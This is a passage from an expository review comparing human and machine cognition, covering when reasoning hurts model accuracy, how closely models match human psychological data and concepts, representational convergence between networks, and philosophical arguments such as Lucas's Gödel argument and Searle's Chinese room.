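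The simple rule "if thinking harms people, it will harm models" was right about three of the six tasks. Predictions improve when they account for why thinking harms people. Liu and colleagues expected the harm to carry over to models where it came from the limits of language or a preference for simple rules, and expected less harm where it came from human memory or a lack of training. The results broadly matched these expectations. But the paper presents the expectations together with the results, so they count for less than predictions published in advance. Some of the human effects are also less well established than others, since only some studies of hidden patterns found that looking for rules made people perform worse.

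Even the bare rule helped find failures, which are uncommon because a chain of thought usually improves answers. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. They drew 50 of the earlier results at random 100,000 times, and no sample had a larger average drop in performance than their own results.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but newer models can still do worse after more reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as a model's reasoning gets longer. On trivial problems, some models write tens or hundreds of times more text than they need for very little gain. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, extra reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant in a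 social situation, but it led them away from a correct first answer on some trick questions about wording and simple physics.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on questions about what other people believe or want, models that reasoned for longer failed more often. That link alone could mean that models write more when a question is hard. But limiting the length of their reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself does some harm.

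Thinking too much may harm models for different reasons than it harms people. One explanation is that small errors accumulate from step to step, as they do when a model copies a long text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes instead that a long chain strains the model's capacity for attention. If either explanation is right, a psychologist's list of difficult tasks would help researchers find where models fail but would do little to explain why.

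### Believable conclusions and likely sentences

Some human errors appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next. Suppose a phone and a case cost $110 together, and the phone costs $100 more than the case. Many people's first thought is that the case costs $10, but the right answer is $5. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports how models did on such puzzles, which psychologists use to test whether people check their first thought. Scores rose abruptly with the ChatGPT models, which had begun to write out their reasoning. The experimenters kept these models from doing so by telling them to give the shortest possible answer, but the models still solved most of the puzzles. Language models therefore do not necessarily make this human-like error, even without a chain of thought.

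Errors in judging logic have been more persistent. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since dogs also need water and aren't flowers. People accept invalid arguments like this one more often when they believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter changes a judgement that should depend only on logical form.

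In 2024, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that models, like people, did better when the logically correct answer agreed with the facts. One of their three tasks was the Wason selection task, in which a person sees four cards and chooses which to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other" and the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the right choice is A and 7. Most people leave out the 7. On this task, however, large models did much better than people and made different kinds of errors.

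These models are also old, and the bias need not have come from human writing, since any system that learns from experience may do better by letting knowledge influence its reasoning. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found a related resemblance between people and models on a new word-analogy task. Words with similar meanings interfered with the right answer for both, which pushed people towards reasoning one step at a time. Russin and colleagues treat this as a starting point for studying the mechanisms, which may differ between people and models.

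Researchers can also try to predict a model's errors without studying people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, first released in 2023, McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued for starting from the problem a language model is trained to solve, which is predicting the next token. This training should make the model better at tasks and answers that are common in ordinary text, even when frequency doesn't affect what is correct.

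Their clearest example is the cipher mentioned earlier. In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of 13 turns "hello" into "uryyb". Decoding works the same way whether or not the message makes sense, yet GPT-4 was far more accurate when the message was a likely sentence. Probability theory offers one way to understand this. For a message m and a coded text c,

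P(m | c) ∝ P(c | m) × P(m)

The first term on the right measures how well the message fits the coded letters, and the second measures how common the message is. Suppose the letters favour the correct message over a near miss by 20 to 1, but the near miss is 100 times more common. A system that combines the two terms will favour the near miss by 5 to 1. This would be a sensible way to guess what someone said in a noisy recording, but the letters of a cipher determine the message exactly, so the second term should make no difference.

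This prediction comes from the training task, but human psychology might have suggested something similar. People also rely on likely words, which is why typists slow down so much on random characters. But a person with pencil and paper can decode one letter at a time and ignore the meaning. When McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, it did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate when the answer was likely, and wrote less reasoning to reach likely answers than unlikely ones. Training a model to reason therefore reduced the effect of word prediction without removing it. Because o1 dates from 2024, the size of the effect in that model is no guide to current systems.

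### How closely models match human answers

Models can look very human or very strange depending on which experiments a researcher picks. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings together 258 experiments from 100 published papers and runs them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments concern common sense, such as judging who is to blame for an accident or where a falling object will land. The system measures whether a model answers as people do, not whether its answers are correct, and many of the questions have no correct answer.

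The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between the model's average answers and people's average answers. A value of 1 would mean that the two sets of averages rise and fall exactly in line. To estimate the highest realistic score, the researchers also compared two random halves of the human participants. After a correction for the smaller samples, the human scores were 0.93 for experiments with text, 0.95 for images and 0.92 for video. The best model scores were 0.59, 0.58 and 0.43.

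If anything, R² overstates how closely the models match people. A model that rated everyone's blame 20 points too high would have the same R², because its ratings would still rise and fall with the human ones. CogGym therefore also compares the whole spread of answers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.10 on text, compared with 0.05 between two groups of people. Models gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked a question, so the researchers obtained the spread by asking them to estimate how a group of people would respond. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) also warns that models often fail to reproduce the diversity of human answers.

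Larger models matched people better. Among models with public parameters, newer ones had no clear advantage on text or images over older ones of the same size. Progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics, coding and science. Wu and colleagues suggest that training suits subjects where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check the answer to a question about blame.

Thin evidence suggests that superhuman ability does not explain why models differ from people. Only 11 of the 258 experiments came with accuracy scores. On these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, averaged 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also resembled people more closely on the experiments where it did better relative to them, the opposite of what one would expect if superhuman ability caused the differences.

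Faulty experiments are a less likely explanation. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers matched the original human ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments. The model also doesn't seem to have gained much from exposure to the published papers. It could name the paper behind an experiment in about 17% of cases, but how well it recognised the papers was not significantly related to how well it matched people.

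The results are a reason to avoid general statements about how human-like these models are. Physical reasoning showed the weakest match on images and video, but even within one topic a model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, sometimes in the same paper. A person's answer to one kind of question is therefore an uncertain guide to a model's answer to another, even when the questions look similar.

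### A model trained on human choices

The models in CogGym had not been specially trained to imitate participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues did train a model to do this, called Centaur, and published it in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychological experiments. The records, called Psych-101, contain more than ten million human decisions in tasks involving gambling, memory, learning from rewards and the like. Centaur learned to predict what each participant would do next.

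Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than several existing models did. It still predicted choices well when the experimenters changed the story around a task. Binz and colleagues see it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. They also report that training on human choices made the network's internal activity a better predictor of brain activity.

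Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, dispute that interpretation. They accept that Centaur predicts choices well, but point out that its developers trained it to do so. They call it an ascription fallacy to infer that the model produces those choices in a human way. Many different procedures can lead to the same choices, so we can't infer the model's procedure from the match.

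The main example is the two-step task, one of the experiments on which Centaur was tested. A player chooses between two rockets. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the first rocket makes a rare trip to the second planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who simply repeats successful choices will take the first rocket again. Someone who plans will switch to the second rocket, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. If the first planet is worth 0.3 and the second 0.6, the first rocket is worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39 and the second 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. People's choices show a mixture of the two strategies.

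Da Pelo and colleagues gave five other language models a description of how the rewards work, without training them on human choices, and measured how well each predicted people's choices. A model that assigns probability p to the choice a person makes receives a penalty of −log p. A coin toss between two options has a penalty of 0.69, while assigning 80% to the option the person chose has a penalty of 0.22. The five models scored close to Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

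This weakens the case that a good score on this task is a sign of human-like processing, but it doesn't show that special training was useless. The comparison covers only one task out of the 160 experiments. Da Pelo and colleagues also couldn't read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers, using a setting that makes a model return its most likely answer nearly every time. The counts may therefore be far from the real probabilities. They call the comparison with Centaur descriptive. They raise a similar objection to the brain data, since an ordinary language model given a description of the task can also produce answers that correlate with brain activity.

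Da Pelo and colleagues make a stronger argument, based on how Centaur works. They list what a person needs for the two-step task, according to standard theories of learning. The person has to update their estimates after each reward, combine the probabilities of the trips with the value of each planet, and remember the first choice until the outcome. Human memory also has room for only three or four items. Centaur meets just one of these requirements, keeping information available, which carries a sixth of the total weight. It has no comparable memory limit, because the whole history of the game is in its context window.

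Some of this scoring depends on the question it is meant to answer. Centaur gets no credit for learning from rewards, on the grounds that its parameters stay fixed during the game, but earlier rewards remain in its context window and can affect its later choices. The zero is fair if the question is whether Centaur learns the way a brain does, but it would be an example of the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf describe if the question is whether Centaur can learn from rewards at all.

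The missing memory limit is harder to dismiss, and it suggests an experiment. People plan less in the two-step task when they have to remember other information at the same time, because planning uses working memory. The experiment would add a list of digits to Centaur's context window, where it wouldn't take up similarly scarce space. If Centaur still planned less, it may have learned how people behave when their memory is full, and so be predicting the effect of a limit it doesn't have. Experimenters can learn more about the cause by changing the memory itself, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave language models only four slots for notes.

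## Whether people and machines form the same concepts

A concept is a way of grouping things, such as "dog", "red" or "dangerous", that a mind uses to recognise new cases and reason about them. A person and a machine can give the same answer using different concepts. If a machine's concepts are close to human ones, people can use their own to guess how it will treat something new, including some of its mistakes. A long record of human-like answers may be a poor guide to the next one if the machine's concepts are very different.

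### Many possible minds in one world

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) argued against drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. He wanted researchers to explore a large space of possible minds, from animals to AI, by comparing their abilities and the designs behind them. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that the space also includes extraterrestrial minds and forms of life that could have evolved but never did.

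Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, later used this picture to warn against generalising from people to machines. Humans share one brain design, so they occupy only a small region of the space of possible minds. *Mind design space*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that even a stranger almost certainly feels anger and sadness, has the standard senses and speaks a language. These traits come from a shared evolutionary history, which a machine doesn't have.

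The number of possible minds is weak evidence about the machines people will build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many possible minds. But there are also infinitely many possible programs for adding two numbers, and all the ones that work give the same sums. Which minds training tends to produce matters more, and two hypotheses predict that they will be similar.

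*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from either could end up with similar models of it. The paper gives three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

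They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to treat two things as similar when they occur together more often than chance would predict. A common measure of this is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

If umbrellas appear in 1% of all scenes but in 40% of rainy ones, the ratio is 40 and its natural logarithm is about 3.7. Suppose every scene has exactly one photograph and one description. A network trained only on the photographs and one trained only on the descriptions will count the same combinations, so both will arrive at 3.7.

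Real photographs and sentences don't match up so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect two networks that receive different information to converge only up to a level set by what the two sources have in common.

Similarly, Wentworth (2021) suggests in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones. To predict whether a ball will break a window across the street, a person needs to know its mass, speed and direction, but not the position of every atom in it. Any other mind making this prediction would benefit from the same short summary. Wentworth adds in a set of slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that such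 summaries must exist fairly often for science to work as it does.

A reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that people with different languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, although all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. This is a good argument against the idea that the world determines a single set of concepts. It is a weaker argument against the claim that minds learn overlapping concepts, because people can usually learn another field's concepts when they need them. The remaining question is how much the concepts overlap, which researchers can try to measure.

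### Comparing two sets of concepts

Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the networks may have different numbers of units and a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. Instead, they usually take the same set of items, measure how similarly each system represents the two items in every pair, and check whether the two tables of similarities agree. Neuroscientists developed this method, called representational similarity analysis. It also works for people, since they can say how alike two things seem.

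Suppose a person and two networks judge a red strawberry, a yellow banana, a red fire engine and a yellow school bus. Four items make six pairs.

| Pair | Person (1–10) | Network A (0–1) | Network B (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine and school bus | 9 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Strawberry and banana | 8 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Strawberry and fire engine | 4 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Banana and school bus | 3 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
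| Strawberry and school bus | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Banana and fire engine | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The scales differ, so the researcher ranks the pairs in each column from most to least similar. If d is the difference between a pair's ranks in two columns and m is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means no overall relationship. Network A swaps the two middle pairs in the list and the bottom two, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation with the person is 0.89. Network B puts colour before kind. Four of its pairs are two places away from their position in the person's list, so Σd² is 16 and the correlation is 0.54.

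Network B still gets a fairly high score because, like the person, it places the banana far from the fire engine. Another measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, is the share of an item's closest neighbours that two systems have in common. With one neighbour each, the person and Network A match on all four items, for a score of 1, while the person and Network B match on none, for a score of 0. This is because the person puts the strawberry next to the banana and Network B puts it next to the fire engine. A claim that two systems have similar concepts therefore depends partly on the measure.

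### How far networks agree with each other

Huh and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour score, with ten neighbours for each item. They first compared 78 networks that process images and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared the neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks.

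The highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the resemblance between networks that learned from words and networks that learned from pictures is real, but it is far from a shared model of the world. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

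Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can appear more alike just because they are larger. A network that represents each item with more numbers has more opportunities for accidental correlation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 comparisons, and the best of the 900 scores will look high even if no two layers are meaningfully similar.

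To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and recalculated the score many times. Any similarity that survives shuffling is accidental. They set a threshold τ that accidental scores exceed at most 5% of the time, and converted each real score s into

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with 0 for any score below the threshold. If the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20. For one common measure of overall structure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but not about the distances between them.

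Even that agreement is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that an item's nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very near. If the collection contains only one other car, it will be a car's nearest match in both networks. With many cars, the nearest match in an image network may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it is the same make of car from any angle. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the measure wasn't failing. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between words and pictures held steady.

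The two papers are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1%, so what they call local agreement is agreement about broad groups. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) raises a further problem: local and overall measures usually differ both in the size of the structures they cover and in how they treat distances. A researcher who finds that only the local score holds up can't tell which difference was responsible.

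Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models are still becoming more similar to image networks. They repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newer models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer went with greater similarity to the image network. The earlier trend partly continued when ability was measured by predicting text or completing everyday descriptions. The comparison kept the same image network throughout, so the results don't rule out more convergence if both kinds of network improve together.

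Missing detail in the captions explains part of the gap. Longer captions brought the networks closer, but the improvement stopped at about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues therefore prefer the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular creature perceives it, such as through temperature for a tick or echoes for a bat. On this view, image networks and language models share broad categories such as cars and animals but arrange the members of each category differently.

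*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim than the Platonic one, namely that networks trained on large amounts of data may develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself. This is the better reading of the present results, because bats, ticks and people live in the same world without needing to represent it in the same way.

### Choosing the odd one out

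Networks could agree with each other and still differ from people, so their agreement doesn't show whether machines have human concepts. To compare machines and people directly, researchers need to ask both the same questions. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the others. Given a tomato, a cucumber and a fire engine, someone who picks the fire engine is grouping by kind, while someone who picks the cucumber is grouping by colour.

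In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to GPT-3.5, using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using pictures. The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible groups of three. Each model answered about 4.7 million of these, under half a percent, and the researchers compared the answers with a similar number that people had given online.

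Researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for the considerations behind the choices. The procedure gave every object a weight on each of a limited number of dimensions and adjusted the weights until they predicted which object a participant would reject. Researchers then named each dimension based on the objects with the highest weights. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions for people, including "food-related", "wood-related or brown", "tubular" and "weapon-related or danger-related".

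People and both models shared many dimensions, such as those for animals, food, transport and electronics. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black and for several shapes. The models had dimensions for narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues note that lacking a dimension doesn't mean lacking the corresponding ability. People can recognise a vegetable, but in this task they seem to have treated it mainly as food.

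Each system's dimensions predicted its own choices fairly well. The predictions were right 56.7% of the time for GPT-3.5, 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These figures measure how orderly each system's choices were, not how closely the models matched people. The number of dimensions isn't evidence of a match either, because the researchers kept 66 for each model to equal the number for people.

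Du and colleagues made similarity tables for 48 objects using models whose internal activity they could inspect. Tables based on the models' choices correlated with the human table at 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which processes only text. Tables based on internal activity correlated with the human table at 0.42 for Qwen2-VL and 0.49 for Llama 3.1. The two Qwen2-VL tables correlated with each other at only 0.38. A model can therefore make fairly human choices while its internal activity, at least as measured here, arranges the same objects quite differently.

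*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several tasks, such as listing a thing's properties, checking whether it has a given property and rating how similar two things are. People's answers across the tasks fit together into one structure, but the language models' answers did not. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a closer match to people when models had to infer a concept from the text they were given. The models' representations then converged on a structure that changed little with context and predicted human judgements. The difference may come from the models or from the tasks, but either way a single test is a poor basis for saying whether a model has human concepts.

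### Features that people don't use

Some of the clearest evidence that people and machines form different concepts comes from networks that classify photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) starts from a known weakness of these networks. Someone can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network classifies it as a cat. Many researchers had regarded this as a malfunction.

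Ilyas and colleagues made a whole training set of such pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, because a picture of a dog, for example, was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It recognised real cats and other objects much better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that people don't notice but that also occur in photographs of real cats and help to identify them.

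This is a serious problem for the idea that a shared world leads to shared concepts. The patterns are really there in the photographs, and they help a network predict labels. Different networks learn to use the same patterns, even though people don't, which helps to explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. But training can reduce the difference between networks and people. When the researchers removed most of these patterns from the training pictures, the resulting networks were harder to fool.

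Image networks also judge similarity by different features than people do. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that people relied mainly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool, while the networks relied mainly on visual properties. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, by contrast, people paid more attention to colour and shape than the language models did. Human concepts seem to combine visual properties and meaning in proportions that neither image networks nor language models have matched.

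The names of the dimensions are a weak point in this evidence, because someone has to decide what a set of pictures has in common. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used language models to sort such dimensions into broad types. The language models' labels agreed with the majority of human raters for only 52% of the dimensions, although their numerical scores followed the human ratings more closely.

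People's categories and language models' categories may also serve different purposes. A category saves effort by letting one description cover many things, but it hides the differences between them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on how people categorise things. The models formed broad categories much like the human ones. They were worse at reproducing people's judgements of how typical a member is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the paper's measure, the models' categories compressed information more efficiently than people's did.

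That result needn't mean human categories are worse. A person may need to remember that a penguin can't fly, even if leaving this out would make "bird" a tidier group. People use categories to act, explain and talk to each other, and a measure of compression doesn't account for these uses.

### Whether the likeness comes from human text

The simplest explanation for human-like concepts in language models is that people wrote the training text. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that language models organize concepts in ways strikingly similar to WikiData, a large public database of facts. But people also wrote WikiData, so a model could match it by learning how people describe the world, without forming the same concepts independently.

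If this explanation is right, the similarity should be weakest for things that people rarely put into words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings were close to people's in areas such as emotion, but less close on how things look, sound and feel, and on how people move when they use them. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's, and the improvement was linked to its training on images.

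Less reliance on text therefore doesn't always make a model less humanlike. Images gave GPT-4 information that people see but don't fully describe. The improvement even extended to touch, perhaps because things that look rough often feel rough. Similarly, Qwen2-VL, which processes images as well as text, chose more like people than Llama 3.1 did, though the two models also differ in other ways. Xinhua (2025) reports that models with image processing also chose more like people across the larger group Du and colleagues compared.

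Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that an image network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how closely it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and training goal had much larger effects. The networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, and people connect them through knowledge of kings and queens that a photograph doesn't contain.

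Muttenthaler and colleagues also brought the networks closer to people by reweighting and combining the features they already had. They learned the new weights from one set of human judgements, and the match improved on two other sets. So the networks already contained much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently. This counts against the idea that the networks' concepts are entirely alien, though finding the right weights required human judgements.

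Colour may offer a way to test whether the likeness can arise without human descriptions. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appear near each other in photographs and used the counts to arrange the colours by similarity. The arrangement resembled human colour perception, as did one learned from text alone. This agreement between such different sources supports the idea that some structure comes from the world. But people chose what to photograph, and manufacturers design cameras to record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related concern, that AI developers may bias their systems towards human-like representations because they often set out to imitate human thinking.

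A stronger test would use machines that learn from their own actions. The chess program AlphaZero learned without any human games, yet grandmasters later learned some of its concepts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looks for similar representations among networks that predict the results of actions, and calls this area largely unexplored. If such networks learned human-like concepts from sensors unlike human eyes and ears, imitation of people would be a poor explanation for the similarity.

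Researchers have little direct evidence on whether language models will become less human-like as developers rely more on training other than text prediction. The newer models that Koepke and colleagues tested had stopped moving closer to image networks, but so had models trained only to predict text, and to an equal degree, so later training wasn't the cause. In CogGym's psychological experiments, newer models were not clearly closer to people on text or images than older models of the same size. Both results suggest that convergence has slowed, but neither shows that models have begun to move away from people. To find out, researchers would have to give a model the same odd-one-out questions before and after it learns to solve problems by trial and error, and compare both sets of answers with people's.

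## Arguments that machines differ in kind from human minds

The studies of concepts measured how far machines differ from people, and changing the training often changed the result. Some philosophers and scientists argue that machines differ from people in kind, and that no amount of training could remove the difference. Their best-known arguments rest on logic, meaning, the complexity of human behaviour, and the limits of the people who build machines.

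### Truths a machine can't prove

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and construct a statement G that F can't prove.

G is a statement about whole numbers, but Gödel built it so that it is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F did prove G, F could also prove that this proof exists. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.

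The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine, in a paper he presented in 1959 and published in 1961.

1. Any machine that does mathematics works as some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, it can't prove its own statement G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, whichever machine we choose.

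The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and Paul Benacerraf and Solomon Feferman later raised related ones. People may well know that a simple system is consistent, but Lucas needs them to know this about a system that can do everything a mathematician can, and such a system would be enormous and unfamiliar.

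People have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on a few axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Benacerraf concluded that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which machine.

A limit of this sort is also poor evidence of a difference in kind. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would infer from this that his mind works on different principles from other people's.

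The first premise is doubtful too, at least for language models. They make mistakes and contradict themselves, so Gödel's theorem does not limit what they can assert. A model can write that F is probably consistent and that G is therefore probably true, which is about as much as a mathematician can claim for a complicated system. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1947: such theorems apply to machines that never make mistakes and do not settle how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

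Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that whether a computer can do some kind of thinking is a mathematical question, so only a mathematical argument could show that it can't. Mathematicians accept some proofs of this sort, such as Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. No argument that computers can't do some kind of human thinking has won the same acceptance. Rapaport concludes that we know of no logical reason why AI should fail to match human intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying it will succeed.

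### Answers without understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses an English rulebook to find which symbols to write in reply. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that the man lacks.

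1. A program works on symbols according to their form alone.
2. Working on symbols according to their form is not enough to understand them.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The usual objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that the man in the room does the job of a computer's processor, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still understand no Chinese.

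But Searle assumes in his answer that the man would know about any understanding the system had. The man will say no if someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, but the rules will produce a fluent yes if the question is in Chinese. The story doesn't settle which answer to believe.

The story also makes the system seem far smaller than it would be. A language model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion calculations for each token. A man who did one calculation a second would need about 4,400 years to produce one token. Few people have reliable intuitions about what a system of that size could understand. The systems reply therefore leaves the second premise unproven, though it gives no reason to think that any program understands.

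Searle compared a program that simulates understanding to one that simulates a storm, which makes nothing wet. Rapaport replies that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A computer that writes music in the style of Bach is writing music, whether or not the music is good. They disagree, then, about whether simulating understanding produces real understanding, as simulating a composer produces real music.

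Searle's Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect worse answers from a machine, because Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If he is right, a system could pass every test of Chinese and still understand nothing.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a related argument about language models and do draw conclusions about performance. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which each step goes from one token to a likely next one. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 15%, the software selects an answer at random according to those probabilities, and nothing in that step distinguishes the true answer from the false one. They conclude that ungrounded statements are the normal output of such systems,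 and that a larger model will sound better without coming any closer to judging what is true.

This description is accurate, but it leaves out how the network arrives at the probabilities. After "347 × 28 =", the network can rate the correct digits most likely only if it has memorised the product or worked it out, and there are far too many products to memorise. Anyone could also describe a person's speech as a path through likely words. As Keller and Eisenmann argued about the training goal, knowing that a system predicts text doesn't tell us what it has to do to predict it well.

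Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven points at which human and machine judgement diverge, including perception, experience, motivation, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own errors. Some of their examples are unfair comparisons. They say that a model reading a transcript may take a threat such as "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, while a person would notice the speaker's voice and face. But a person who had only the transcript would be limited by the same missing information.

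Another of their examples is a model that splits "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". An awkward split can cause errors, but it doesn't determine the meaning, because the network then adjusts its representation of each token based on context.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also have a more practical worry, that people may accept a language model's answer because it sounds right, without checking it. They call this condition "epistemia". A search engine returns several documents and leaves people to judge them, while a language model returns one fluent answer. People who use the model would face this risk even if it understood every word.

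### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They try to prove that nobody could build a human-like system by training it on human behaviour, even with perfect data and any learning method people might invent.

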